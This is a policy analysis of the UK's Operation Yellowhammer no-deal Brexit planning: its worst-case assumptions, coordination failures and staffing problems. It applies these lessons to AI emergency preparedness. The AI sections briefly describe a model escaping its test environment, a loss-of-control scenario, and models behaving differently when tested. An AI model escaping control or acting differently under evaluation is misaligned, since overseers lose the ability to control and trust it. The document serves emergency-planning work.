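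The earlier lessons exercise, in July 2019, found that late and overly precise assumptions were often hard to adapt when circumstances changed. Quick assumptions that got the direction right were more useful to departments, and the reviewers wanted more outside experts to comment on the assumptions.

One assumption on the published list seems too precise. Planners assumed that up to 282 European fishing vessels might enter British waters illegally or already be there on the first day, including 13 off Northern Ireland. The Treasury's assumption that "some cross-border UK financial services will be disrupted" was too vague to help anyone decide how much to prepare. The lorry assumption was more useful than either because it gave a range and explained how the disruption would come about.

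Some departments were also unsure which assumptions to use. Alongside the worst case, the government had "central case" assumptions, which normally describe what planners expect to happen. When Yellowhammer had been running for well over a year, the Cabinet Office reported that some departments did not fully understand the central case's role. It recommended that CCS and the Department for Exiting the European Union (DExEU) jointly explain how the two sets of assumptions fitted together.

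Finally, the people who most needed the assumptions could not always see them. Departments wanted to share them more readily with national and local planners, but the government treated them as sensitive. The Cabinet Secretariat found that one local resilience forum rewrote much of its traffic plan in the weeks before 31 October because information had been restricted or shared late.

### The leak and the argument over "base" and "worst"

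The Sunday Times published the assumptions on 18 August 2019. On 9 September MPs passed a humble address, a formal request to the Crown for documents, and two days later ministers published the version dated 2 August. Michael Gove stressed that the previous government had drawn up the assumptions and that officials were already updating them.

Sunday Times reporter Rosamund Urwin compared the leaked and released versions of the UK government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019) on Twitter, and the forum post *Government Publishes Operation Yellowhammer Plans* reproduced her comments. She pointed out that her copy was headed "BASE SCENARIO", while the official one was headed "HMG Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions". A website's comparison of the two texts shows that their opening paragraphs differ in little more than abbreviations. The government had also blacked out a paragraph as commercially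 sensitive. Urwin, who had seen it, posted that it was about EU tariffs making British petrol exports uncompetitive.

Her comparison suggested that ministers had relabelled a forecast as a worst case to make it less alarming. The Scottish Government had also described its copy as a "base scenario". In the Commons, Keir Starmer, then Labour's Brexit spokesman, had called the assumptions a "most likely scenario".

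The UK government replied in its *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) that "base scenario" meant the starting conditions, such as the exit date and the UK becoming a third country, on which officials then built the worst case. It added that the Scottish Government had received a note defining a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, rather than the most likely one.

The evidence mostly supports the government. In March 2019, five months before the leak, the auditors had reported that Yellowhammer departments were working to a reasonable worst case. But readers had good reason to be confused. Officials plainly expected some of the assumptions to come true, such as French customs controls, in which they would soon record high confidence. Other assumptions were reassuring, including that electricity and gas connections would keep working. The heading did not show which statements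 were forecasts and which were deliberately severe. The public could not reasonably be expected to work out how the central and worst cases related if departments themselves were unsure.

Even a properly labelled worst case is awkward to publish. Opponents of the policy can treat it as a prediction, as Starmer did, and supporters can treat it as a threat, as Hammond had found with his warnings in 2016. It can also read as an admission of failure. Ten days after launching a large advertising campaign to get people ready for Brexit, the government published an assumption that readiness would stay low and fall further, partly because it had not clearly decided how Britain would leave. Another assumption was that its arrangements for the Irish border would probably prove unsustainable.

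Gove had promised to publish revised assumptions together with the measures for dealing with them. On 8 October the government released a 155-page readiness report describing its preparations in nine policy areas and how it had developed the Yellowhammer assumptions (Johnstone, 2019, *Government Brexit bible sheds light on Yellowhammer development*). Eight days later the auditors published the new traffic figures. If ministers had released the report and the figures in the summer, before the leak, people would still have argued about them, but they could have seen each risk next to the government's plan for it.

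### Scenarios for AI

Researchers have written many scenarios for AI emergencies. Few contain the kind of figures that a hospital or council could plan with.

The 2024 AI emergency study by Wasil and colleagues used such scenarios in a five-step method: name a threat, describe a plausible situation in which it occurs, ask how the government would detect it, ask how the government could respond, and look for gaps. The researchers stated their premises, including that AI progress could speed up once AI systems do AI research and that developers might be unable to control their systems' goals. They accepted that if every premise proved false, some of the threats would be much less likely.

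In the researchers' loss-of-control scenario, a developer's safety staff fear that its new system may soon hack its way out of the secure research space, but its leaders refuse to slow down. Within days or months, the system is far more capable than the best human scientists. The researchers propose that the government stop development, secure the model's weights and bring experts together within 48 hours of detecting the danger. Their plan for stolen weights focuses almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can take a model back once others have copied it.

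Some of this was speculation in 2024 but has since happened. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent broke out of its test environment. That makes the scenario a more useful starting point, but it still describes the crisis from inside a company and the White House. A power station manager would not learn from it what might stop working, or for how long.

It is also hard to know when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Tests might not settle the question, because a model may behave differently during testing. If a system gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed, attempts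 to contain it might fail. The report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures.

Yellowhammer's planners knew when a no-deal exit could happen, so they didn't need a threshold for declaring a crisis. In an AI emergency, officials might have to declare one while the developer was still treating the same events as a software fault.

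Later work comes closer to planning assumptions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy. Severity and persistence correspond to the two parts of the lorry assumption, how far traffic would fall and how long it would take to recover. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little research covers what to do after an AI system has escaped control, and proposes a framework for containing it and making infrastructure more resilient.

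Governments and researchers have also begun to rehearse. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. RAND has run a series of exercises in which participants play senior American officials deciding how to respond to an AI crisis.

### Planning while experts disagree about timing

There may be only a few years to prepare. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg.

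Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree about what would follow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They expect the pace at which people and organisations change to determine how soon the effects are felt. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

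So the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how quickly it will change everything else. Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although they do not assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, which is a strong argument for emergency planning even on their slower timetable.

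People who disagree about how likely a worst case is can still agree to prepare for it, so planners do not have to settle the dispute first. The easiest case to start with is the sudden loss of a popular model, because planning for it requires no forecast about superintelligence and the damage would grow as AI use spreads.

Planning for AI outages but putting off loss of control until experts agree would be a mistake. Ministers made a similar choice in 2016, when they prepared for turbulence in the markets, where the effects would be immediate, but not for the harder scenario. A minister could defend the delay with every argument Hammond gave the committee, namely that the plans might leak, that the danger seems years away, and that nobody knows what it will look like.

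### An illustration: losing a widely used model

The following planning assumption is an illustration, and all its percentages are invented. In it, a government order or a developer's decision withdraws one of the most widely used AI models without notice. The scenario is based on the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but the duration below is deliberately a little longer than that of the export controls in that case.

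| Part | Assumption | Confidence | Evidence that would revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None; all users lose access on a Monday morning | Medium | Laws or contracts that guarantee a notice period |
| Duration | 30 days | Medium | The length of real suspensions; exemptions for essential services |
| Services hit | Call centres, benefits offices, medical note-taking and software maintenance; the model does 30–50% of the work in affected offices | Low | A survey of which services depend on the model, including through other companies' products |
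| Fallback capacity | None on day one; by day seven, staff and rival models cover 20–50% of the lost work | Low | Drills without the model; rival developers' figures on spare capacity |
| Result | Offices do 50–70% of their normal work on day one and 60–85% by day seven | Low | Any change in the figures above |

The result is simple arithmetic. If the model did half of an office's work and the office could recover a fifth of that by day seven, it would be at 60% of normal. If the model did 30% and the office could recover half of that, it would be at 85%. Confidence in the result is low because confidence in the figures behind it is low.

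The fallback figure needs the most care. When a popular model disappears, its users will all turn to the same few rivals and could slow them down for existing users, much as lorries without papers would have delayed lorries with them in a no-deal Brexit. The rivals may also have problems of their own, as several did in the outages of 3 September 2026.

A hospital manager could use the table to ask whether the records department could get through a week at 60% of normal capacity. A local resilience forum could ask which of its members would run into difficulty at once. Both would need to see the assumption, so the government should write it for publication, without naming a company, and print the planned response beside it. It should label the table a worst case and keep the central estimate separate.

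Officials can issue a first version before they have good data. "Affected offices could lose up to half their capacity for a month" would be enough to start with. They could then review it every three months and after any suspension lasting more than a day. The fallback figure would be the easiest to improve, since an office can switch off its AI model for a day and measure how much work still gets done.

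## Who was in charge, and how coordination failed

A planning assumption helps only if somebody can make every department act on it. For the first three years of Brexit preparation, nobody in the British government clearly had that power. A committee under Michael Gove had much more of it from the summer of 2019, but still no minister was responsible for the border as a whole.

### DExEU and its rivals

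DExEU was supposed to lead and coordinate every department's work, but according to the National Audit Office it shared the job from the start. The Cabinet Office's Europe Unit also supported the withdrawal strategy, and the Treasury had to approve business cases for large projects.

In summer 2016, DExEU asked departments to list the areas of their work that leaving the EU would affect, what they might have to do about each one, and where they depended on others. The auditors thought this gave the government a solid basis for judging the size of the task, even though the lists missed some issues.

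When departments needed a decision on a question that involved several of them, they did not know where to take it, and the auditors found cases where this delayed work. The auditors had pointed out the complicated structure of boards as early as 2017. The Public Accounts Committee then urged the government to simplify it, but the government disagreed. Frequent changes in leadership cannot have helped. DExEU had three permanent secretaries in less than four years, and the Border Delivery Group had three directors general between 2017 and 2019.

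Departments reported to DExEU every month on their strands of work, but DExEU did not make the results freely available to them or encourage them to build their own contacts with one another. So a department waiting for another's computer system could not simply look up whether the system was late.

DExEU reasonably wanted to protect the UK's negotiating position, because a list of late no-deal projects would have shown the EU how weak the threat of walking away was. But it withheld the list from civil servants who already knew how late their own projects were and needed to know about everyone else's.

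The secrecy also removed an easy check on the reports. A department that depends on someone else's project has a strong motive to challenge an optimistic report about it, if it can see the report. DExEU itself had little independent assurance that the reports were accurate, and it poorly understood how one missed milestone would affect the rest. The government's own project experts, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, could have done some of the checking, but reviewed only five high-priority strands between June and October 2017. They carried out 32 reviews between April and October 2019, when there was much less time to fix problems.

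### The XO Committee

The government created the XO Committee alongside a second committee of ministers, EU Exit Strategy (XS). It also simplified the groups of officials beneath them, so a department that needed a decision had an obvious place to get one.

Officials who spoke to the Cabinet Secretariat generally welcomed the pace and precision of the new arrangements. One episode supports their view. In early September CCS warned that the Clearing Hub, which moved civil servants to urgent posts, would not meet demand. XO took up the problem, Gove and the prime minister wrote to departments, and by the end of October the command posts had no critical gaps.

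Only XO could make some decisions, so work could stall until the committee reached them. Departments told the Cabinet Office that the speed of XO's requests sometimes made it hard to work together on issues that involved several of them. The government most needed a committee for those issues. The Cabinet Office recommended giving departments more time to prepare advice.

In daily meetings, ministers also tended to favour questions they could settle in a day. The Cabinet Secretariat observed that deciding where to put temporary sites and roadworks was more satisfying than working out how many customs agents the country would need. Customs agents fill in the declarations that traders would have needed from the first day of a no-deal exit, and ministers could not have supplied more agents at a week's notice.

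The limits of XO's authority were also unclear. Departments were unsure whether XO or the National Security Council dealt with illegal incursions into British waters, until XS settled the matter. The Treasury thought tax and spending decisions belonged in Budgets and spending reviews, while others thought XO was an exceptional body that could make them. A smaller group of ministers then handled the sensitive economic questions, which satisfied the Treasury but left other departments worried about what they were missing.

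Project Kingfisher, the Treasury's scheme for rescuing important companies that ran into temporary trouble because of no deal, shows how dangerous this could be. The Treasury saw it as a new label and a larger team for an existing process. After a paper went to XO in August, some ministers took Kingfisher for a contingency programme with resources standing ready, more like Yellowhammer. If many firms had failed at once, those ministers would have been counting on help that did not exist in the form they expected.

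A committee that meets daily suits the last three months before a deadline, but it would have been a poor way to run the previous three years, when departments needed time to design systems and recruit people. The auditors suggested adjusting the balance between quick decisions and wider discussion as the work changes.

### The border

More than 20 departments, agencies and public bodies help to manage the UK border, and their aims conflict. The tax authority wants to collect revenue, the Home Office wants secure immigration controls, and the Department for Transport wants lorries to keep moving. Letting lorries through without checks would have kept Dover open, but with some loss of revenue and immigration control. Somebody had to decide how much of each to give up, and no minister was accountable for the result.

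The government had created the Border Delivery Group in spring 2017 to bring these bodies together. The group sat inside the tax authority and reported to two senior officials. It passed information from front-line staff to policymakers, and the auditors credited structures like it with finding inconsistencies between departments' plans. But it could not instruct a department to change a plan, because each department answered to its own minister. The group had no minister of its own, so it also could not contribute when Cabinet ministers cleared policies by letter.

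The committee above it, the Border Planning Executive Group, was made up of senior officials and was supposed to direct border policy. It also had no minister to report to, and departments were unsure whether it took decisions.

Several officials recalled that there were a lot of "coordinators" in the weeks before 31 October. Departments had to supply their no-deal border plans twice, because the Border Delivery Group and DExEU both asked for them. Adding coordinators could not help much, since a coordinator can find that two departments' plans conflict but cannot make either department change its plan.

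XO solved part of the problem because Gove, as chair, could give political direction. More than a third of its agenda items between August and October concerned the flow of goods and people. But a border question might go to one minister or to the whole committee, depending on whether and how it reached the agenda. Ministers spent a surprising amount of time on whether to delay abolishing a tax relief for parcels worth less than £15. Keeping the relief might have prevented postal delays, but the question was too minor for the most powerful committee in the preparations, and it got there because no one below had the authority to settle it.

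Similar confusion affected EU funding, even without the pressure of lorry queues. The UK took part in 15 programmes that funded cross-border cooperation. The business department oversaw the policy, the communities ministry was responsible for nine of the programmes, and the devolved administrations ran the other six. The Cabinet Office advised on managing grants, DExEU coordinated the no-deal work, and the Treasury controlled the commitments. Departments often could not work out who should take a problem to ministers.

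### Kent

Most of the expected queues would have formed on Kent's roads, so the county's local resilience forum had to plan for them while dealing with several government departments at once. The Cabinet Office concluded that Kent needed a single person or team in Whitehall to manage the relationship.

The Cabinet Secretariat described a local forum that struggled to get agreement on the sites it would need on the first day of no deal. The forum had to go between the tax authority, the Border Delivery Group and the Department for Transport, and in the final weeks it sometimes received unclear or conflicting decisions. The Secretariat did not name the forum. Kent's is the most likely, though XO also spent time on Hampshire because of the port of Portsmouth.

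A forum cannot brief the police, prepare the land or put up signs until it knows which site to use. Each of the three bodies may have had good reasons for its decision, but the forum had no way to find out which decision to follow.

Whitehall also got poor information back from local forums. The Cabinet Office found that their reports were often of limited use because they left out the knock-on effects of the problems they described, and it suggested training the forums. Training would have helped, but a forum that Whitehall had told only part of the plan could hardly have worked out how a blocked road would affect the rest of it.

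### The Palantir trial and the dashboard

The government held extensive border data in more than 120 separate IT systems, but legal and technical obstacles made the data hard to combine. In a November 2018 study, the software company SAS proposed joining different agencies' data sets. Officials made a long-term programme responsible for buying such a system, a decision that frustrated the ministers who took office the following summer.

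In August 2019 the data company Palantir offered a free four-week trial of its existing border system and promised to have it working by 31 October. The Cabinet Secretariat described the deadline as five weeks away at that point, which would date the offer to late September, so officials may have spent some weeks on it before then. The Cabinet Office found that it could not readily accept a free trial, even from a supplier it had already approved, and that it could not share the necessary data. The Border Delivery Group had to arbitrate between the tax authority, the Home Office, the Cabinet Office and Palantir over the rules for sharing data. The final contract was limited in scope and more than 80 pages long.

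Some of this caution was justified, because tax and immigration records are sensitive and a free trial can leave a government dependent on the supplier. But officials could have settled most of the rules in 2017 or 2018, before they had a particular company in mind. An AI emergency would raise the same difficulty. Investigators might need a developer's internal logs, or access to the model itself, within hours, so they would need to have agreed the terms in advance.

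Ministers also wanted one up-to-date picture of the preparations. DExEU was still collecting reports monthly, but XO met daily, so DExEU built a dashboard. Uploading, collating and checking departments' returns by hand every day took the equivalent of five full-time staff. Officials had no common definition of the risks, so the dashboard made subjective judgements look objective and invited comparisons between unlike things.

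Even so, the dashboard improved with use. Senior officials took more interest in their entries once they had to answer in XO meetings for what the entries showed, and the entries became more accurate. This is fairly good evidence against DExEU's earlier secrecy, since the same kind of report improved once other people could see it. Tight security still kept most civil servants from using the dashboard.

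### Yellowhammer's command system

CCS designed a separate system for managing the disruption itself. It was meant to start before exit day and run around the clock.

- Departments had their own operations centres.
- Five impact groups brought departments together to deal with borders and supplies, local effects, businesses, security, and events outside the UK.
- Liaison officers represented their departments in the impact groups. CCS sent its own officers too.
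- Situation reports told the centre what was happening.
- CCS ran a central secretariat, with teams for policy, for operations and for the overall picture.

If queues in Kent had stopped fuel reaching a town, the local forum would have reported it, and liaison officers from the business and transport departments could have worked out a response together. Ministers would have needed to step in only to settle a disagreement or make an unusually hard choice.

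Departments told the Cabinet Office that the system was broadly fit for purpose and better than the version they had used in the spring. Some thought it could be a model for other crises. Departments especially valued having impact groups in the same building as the secretariat. Their approval is some evidence in the system's favour, because they had used it in a large exercise and in the days before the stand-down, but it had never had to handle a real shortage.

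Its weaknesses were mostly in coordination between departments. Responsibility for traffic management and fisheries was unclear. Three bodies helped contact EU member states, and officials did not know how the three related to one another. Information passed more easily from departments to the centre than from the centre to departments, so several departments had trouble finding out about the stand-down. Staff in different operations centres did not always talk to each other directly and relied on meeting in the impact groups.

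That put a heavy load on the liaison officers, who had to know their department's policy and stay in touch with it. The government had not found enough of them, and some had to cover several groups whose meetings clashed. The more groups an officer covered, the less contact they had with their department. CCS assigned its own officers by shift, so a group might get a different person each time.

### The argument over lead departments

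British emergency planning normally gives each risk to a lead department. The energy department leads on power cuts, for example, and the Treasury on disruption to the banks. This works well when one department has most of the knowledge and powers, but it did not suit borders in a no-deal exit or Covid-19.

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead government department model for whole-system emergencies, which affect all of government and society. The Cabinet Office would instead lead preparation, monitor other departments and help them correct problems. The health department had been in charge at the start of the pandemic. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reported that Gove told the Inquiry the government had asked too much of the department and should have recognised a whole-system crisis sooner.

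The government replied that it would keep lead departments and give the Cabinet Office a larger role in the most catastrophic risks (UK Government, 2025). It argued that the department responsible for a sector day to day understands it best and has the best relationships with it. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" in her *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), and gave the reply to this recommendation as one of her examples.

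According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (July 2025), the office now "co-leads" each whole-system risk and has written an internal plan for each catastrophic one, with thresholds for taking over the response. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supplies, other departments would look after their own sectors, such as schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. The government warned that duplicating departments' responsibilities at the centre would confuse everyone about whom to talk to.

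In November 2025, after studying how ministers took decisions during the pandemic, the Inquiry recommended a strategy group and an operational group for long emergencies, similar to the division between XS and XO. It also recommended a central taskforce to commission advice and bring the data together in one place (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry Recommendations*). In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government's crisis handbook, the Amber Book, now contained principles for such a taskforce (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 25th March 2026*, 2026).

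The government still had lead departments in July 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reported on progress. It had promised to publish what it expects of them by the end of 2025, but by September 2026 the target was the last three months of 2026, according to the UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). This is a small delay by government standards, but the missing document would explain who does what.

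### Who would lead in an AI emergency

The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (August 2023) lists lead departments for 46 types of emergency. It has no entry for AI, though it omits a few risks for national security reasons. In an AI emergency, officials would have to find the lead department by looking up whatever the AI had disrupted.

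| What has gone wrong | Who leads on the 2023 list |
|---|---|
| Banks and payments | Treasury |
| Hospitals and social care in England | Department of Health and Social Care |
| Electricity and gas in Great Britain | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Government services not covered elsewhere | No named lead; the Cabinet Office supports the response |
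| A model has escaped its operators but has not yet disrupted anything | No entry |

The sudden loss of a widely used model would affect several departments' sectors at once. Each department could look after its own sector, but none would have the job of calling the developer or asking rival companies to give hospitals priority over call centres. If it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and runs the response in the meantime. That is a sensible fallback for a rare surprise, but the government has had plenty of warning about AI and has no reason to leave the decision until the first hours of an emergency.

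Ministers gave little sign in early 2026 that they had made it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) explained that the National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic, or long-term, risk. Loss of control was in the science department's own register. Narayan (2026) was asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations for loss of control across government. The written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, described research by the AI Security Institute but named no mechanism. The Cabinet Office has thresholds for taking charge of catastrophic risks, but may not have any for risks it classes as chronic.

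The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) records that by the autumn Narayan had posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business and science department. The security minister, the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the prime minister's new AI committee also each had a share of the work. All of them have a good reason to be involved, as the 20 bodies at the border did in no-deal planning.

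The reasons for having a single lead are speed and the need to settle disagreements between departments. A developer that discovers a dangerous failure at midnight should have one official to call, and so should a foreign government. Someone must also decide whether shutting down a model is worth the damage to the services that use it. If the health department and the Treasury disagree about that, coordination alone will not resolve it.

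The government's objection about duplication is serious. A central AI body could not know how every hospital and bank uses the technology, and it would waste time trying. DExEU is also a warning, because the government created it as the single body to coordinate exit and departments still did not know where to go. If CAISI became the lead agency in the United States, it could easily become another Border Delivery Group, expert and well connected but unable to make a larger department change its plans.

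The government could get round the objection by dividing the work as it would in a power cut. One minister would lead on the AI system itself, including contact with the developer and any decision to restrict a model, while departments dealt with the effects on their own sectors. The obvious choice in Britain is the AI minister, working from the Cabinet Office, with the AI Security Institute as technical adviser. The prime minister would need to state in advance that this minister can direct other departments during an AI emergency, because otherwise the minister would be just another coordinator.

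Giving the job to the AI minister carries two risks. A minister who spends most of the year promoting AI may be slow to declare that it has caused an emergency, so the institute's director should be able to call a meeting of the Cabinet committee without the minister's permission. The minister could also become a bottleneck, as XO did, so senior officials should have written authority to take smaller decisions, such as telling a local forum which backup service to use. Each forum should have one named contact who can get an answer from those officials.

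## Keeping staff and plans ready through repeated deadlines

A local forum's named contact could easily have moved to another job by the time an AI emergency came. Yellowhammer's planners prepared for an exit in the spring of 2019, sent their borrowed staff back, and had to find and train people again for the autumn. They had begun a third round when ministers called it off.

Some preparations stayed usable longer than others. Draft laws could sit unused for months. Planning assumptions held until something changed in the French ports or among British traders. Trained people were the hardest to keep, because they returned to their normal work, changed jobs or decided that they had done their share.

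### Three rounds of preparation

After the Cabinet agreed in December 2018 to prioritise no-deal work, CCS paused everything except a short list of essential activities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Q4 2018-19 update for Minister for Implementation* (2019). CCS planned to train people across government for command posts and to run the emergency response from late February until the summer. In late March, Civil Service World's *Brexit staff redeployments revealed as ministers prepare to trigger Operation Yellowhammer* reported that ministers would decide within days whether to activate the plans. The operations centre then ran until the second week of April.

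The EU's agreement to postpone the exit to 31 October ended the first round of no-deal preparations. On 11 April officials agreed to wind the operation down in a "careful, considered and orderly way", according to a leaked letter quoted in *Operation Yellowhammer planning for no-deal Brexit 'stood down'* (Blackman, 2019). Work began on removing the special lane layout on the M20 in Kent. The Irish Times' *UK stands down 6,000 no-deal Brexit staff after spending £1.5bn* reported that the 6,000 staff would return to their normal duties and that about 4,500 new recruits had no clear role.

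To avoid starting again from nothing, CCS proposed in the Cabinet Office's *Q1 2019-20 update for Minister for Implementation* (2019) to "mothball" the command structure in April and May while revising the assumptions. It would update the contingency plans by July, then rebuild the structure and train staff from August to October. It expected people to leave their posts during the gap, and some risks to be worse in autumn and winter, when the country would have less spare energy capacity. A Cabinet Office official noted that matching April's readiness in October would mean more Yellowhammer work from as early as June, so the six-month extension gave planners about two months' rest.

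The wider exit workforce kept growing after the stand-down. According to the National Audit Office's *The cost of EU Exit preparations* (2020), 12 departments had 16,437 people on exit work at the end of March 2019, 17,282 at the end of June and 20,090 at the end of September. All departments together had at least 18,000 in March and more than 22,000 in October. Many of these people were writing policy and building systems needed under any form of exit. The people the government lost between deadlines were mostly from the much smaller group who would have staffed the emergency response.

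The Department for Work and Pensions kept the equivalent of 3,690 full-time staff whom it had expected to release, and had them clear backlogs of benefit decisions from April. It could then have moved people to exit work in October without immediately affecting claimants. The staff did useful work even though a no-deal exit never happened.

In October, Gove activated the plans a second time, although Johnson had already asked the EU for an extension (Johnstone, 2019, *Operation Yellowhammer stood down and Get Ready for Brexit comms campaign paused*). The government stood the operation down on 28 October, the day new speed restrictions and diversions took effect on Kent's roads.

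Planning for a third activation began within weeks. In *Preparing for Exiting the EU* (2019), a letter to local forums, a Welsh Government official wrote that Wales would have its arrangements partly working by mid-January and fully working by the end of the month. His team had little capacity left for its ordinary work. On 23 December, after MPs had backed the withdrawal agreement, the head of DExEU told officials to stop no-deal planning "with immediate effect", according to LBC's *Government stops no-deal Brexit planning with 'immediate effect'* (2020).

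| Round | Ended | Kept | Revised or rebuilt | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, spring 2019 | 11 April 2019 | Outline of the command structure, draft laws, warehouse space for medicines | Assumptions, contingency plans, training, ferry capacity | Many of the volunteers |
| Second, October 2019 | 28 October 2019 | Command structure, training courses, records of who had filled which post | Assumptions and staffing needs, under review from November | Most of the volunteers, who did not want to return |
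| Third, due in January 2020 | 23 December 2019, before activation | Some trained staff, still in post when Covid-19 arrived | Work halted | Plans for another large exercise |

### The Clearing Hub

*How the Civil Service has prepared for EU Exit* (Coats, 2019) explains that the government needed the Clearing Hub, which CCS ran, because by early 2019 there was no time to advertise posts, interview candidates and settle them in. Human resources staff instead paired departments that had little exit work with departments that had a lot, and the less busy ones released people from jobs that could wait.

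Coats, a senior civil servant, reported that the system filled 1,800 posts within three months and had people to spare. The Cabinet Secretariat and the National Audit Office both give 1,300 for that round. Coats may have included people who moved within their own department.

For October, departments asked for about 2,600 people, which was twice the lower figure for the spring and 44% more than Coats's figure. The Cabinet Secretariat partly blamed this on departments' reluctance to give up other policy work. The Cabinet Office found that some departments had not worked out their needs rigorously, and that some expected the hub to find people with very specific skills almost at once.

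By 29 October officials had cut the list to 1,877 posts and filled 88% of them, or about 1,650. That was about 64% of the number originally requested, though some of those requests were probably unnecessary. Officials had put command posts first and filled 97% of them. Five departments supplied 1,164 of the people on loan, led by the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Work and Pensions with more than 330 each. Others came from the civil service's graduate scheme, specialist professions, and a tax authority team that helps with surges in work.

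The operation was less ready than the 97% implies. Many people reached their posts too close to the start of operations, and the Cabinet Office thought many in key roles had probably missed the training for them. Slow security vetting and difficulties transferring clearances between departments delayed some people. Liaison officers were already in short supply, and some did not know enough about their own department's plans.

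CCS also began round-the-clock work with too few staff to keep going on reasonable hours. Many people who had expressed interest in volunteering never trained or turned up for shifts, and CCS would probably have had to appeal for more volunteers during the crisis. Some volunteers and some of their managers had not realised how much time the work would take. CCS struggled to reach all its staff because some could not use the office system from home and others had not signed up for alerts.

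### Why belief in no deal mattered

The government depended on volunteers, and by autumn fewer people were willing to help. The Cabinet Secretariat said this was because those who had volunteered in the spring had little desire to do so again, the public argument about Brexit had become more bitter, and civil servants were less inclined to believe that no deal would happen.

Volunteers had to give up their normal jobs for shifts in an operations centre whatever happened on exit day, but the work would matter only if the UK left without a deal. Managers asked to release them were certain to lose staff, possibly for nothing. After one cancelled deadline, people could reasonably expect another, and by October Parliament had also passed a law intended to stop a no-deal exit.

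The people who doubted that no deal would happen turned out to be right, but the government needed full operations centres even if the chance was only one in five. Because it recruited volunteers, its readiness depended on how likely thousands of individuals thought no deal was. Letters from Gove and the prime minister helped to fill the posts in the last weeks, when it was too late to train many of the new arrivals.

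The Cabinet Office expected the third round to be even harder, because recruitment would run into Christmas and most volunteers did not want to return. It recommended working out incentives quickly, giving every team someone to keep in touch with its volunteers, and planning for a serious shortfall. The reviewers thought that the poor welcome some departments had given newcomers would also put people off.

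### Training and exercises

About 15,000 civil servants had training and practice in crisis management as part of Yellowhammer, according to the *Witness Statement of Katharine Hammond* (2023), by the director of CCS. For the autumn, CCS and the departments arranged the training as a ladder:

1. **Foundation.** People took an online course on how the system worked. Far more of them used it than had used the spring version, although security restrictions made it awkward to open.
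2. **Role.** Liaison officers and the leaders of operations centres had training for their own jobs.
3. **Team.** Departments ran their own practice sessions with "exercise in a box", a set of materials from the centre that they could adapt.
4. **Whole system.** Everyone practised together in a large exercise.

New CCS staff also shadowed experienced colleagues on shift. Departments were supposed to record who had trained, but reviewers could not tell to what extent they had. Without those records, officials would have struggled to know which of the 15,000 to call back for January.

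Exercise Yellow Prepare took place in February 2019, before the first deadline. Exercise Yellow Rehearse came before the second and was much broader. It involved all the departments' operations centres, the devolved administrations, the impact groups, specialist advisers and the central secretariat, and participants had to respond to one another more than in February. Exercise Yellow Prime gave ministers practice in the new ways of working and in taking decisions at different levels.

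Participants widely rated Yellow Rehearse the most useful part of the programme, and reviewers thought it had made the system ready. These are only opinions, but they are plausible because Yellowhammer's main weaknesses were in coordination between departments. A department could run its operations centre well in an exercise on its own and never discover that it disagreed with another department about who managed traffic. The Welsh Government also used the exercises to test how its local forums would report to London.

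Liaison officers did not always attend the exercise, and the people who helped to write its scenarios were confused about what the organisers wanted. Reviewers recommended another exercise on the same scale before January that included some national security problems. They were right to want a repeat, since many of the people who had learned from the first would not be there.

### Stored legislation

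Ministers also prepared laws in advance, using statutory instruments, which are laws that ministers make under powers from an Act of Parliament and that MPs cannot amend. By 12 February 2019 the government had put 412 exit instruments before Parliament and might still have had 200 to go (Fox, 2019, *Can the government get all its Brexit Statutory Instruments through Parliament*). The Public Law Project counted 622 in the 2017–19 session, about a third of all the instruments that ministers produced (*Tsunami of EU withdrawal laws rubber stamped*). A minister later said in a debate that the total before the exit in January 2020 was more than 630 (Parallel Parliament, 2020, *European Union Withdrawal (Consequential Modifications) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020*).

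The pace led to mistakes. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, found that ministers had needed 97 instruments to correct errors in earlier ones. MPs spent 11 minutes debating a 26-page instrument that made 36 changes to financial services law.

The instruments were nevertheless easier to keep ready than the staff. Many were due to take effect on "exit day", a defined term. When the UK left with an agreement, Parliament needed only a short provision to move their start to the end of the transition period. That provision is in the schedule *Consequential and transitional provision etc* of the Act that approved the agreement.

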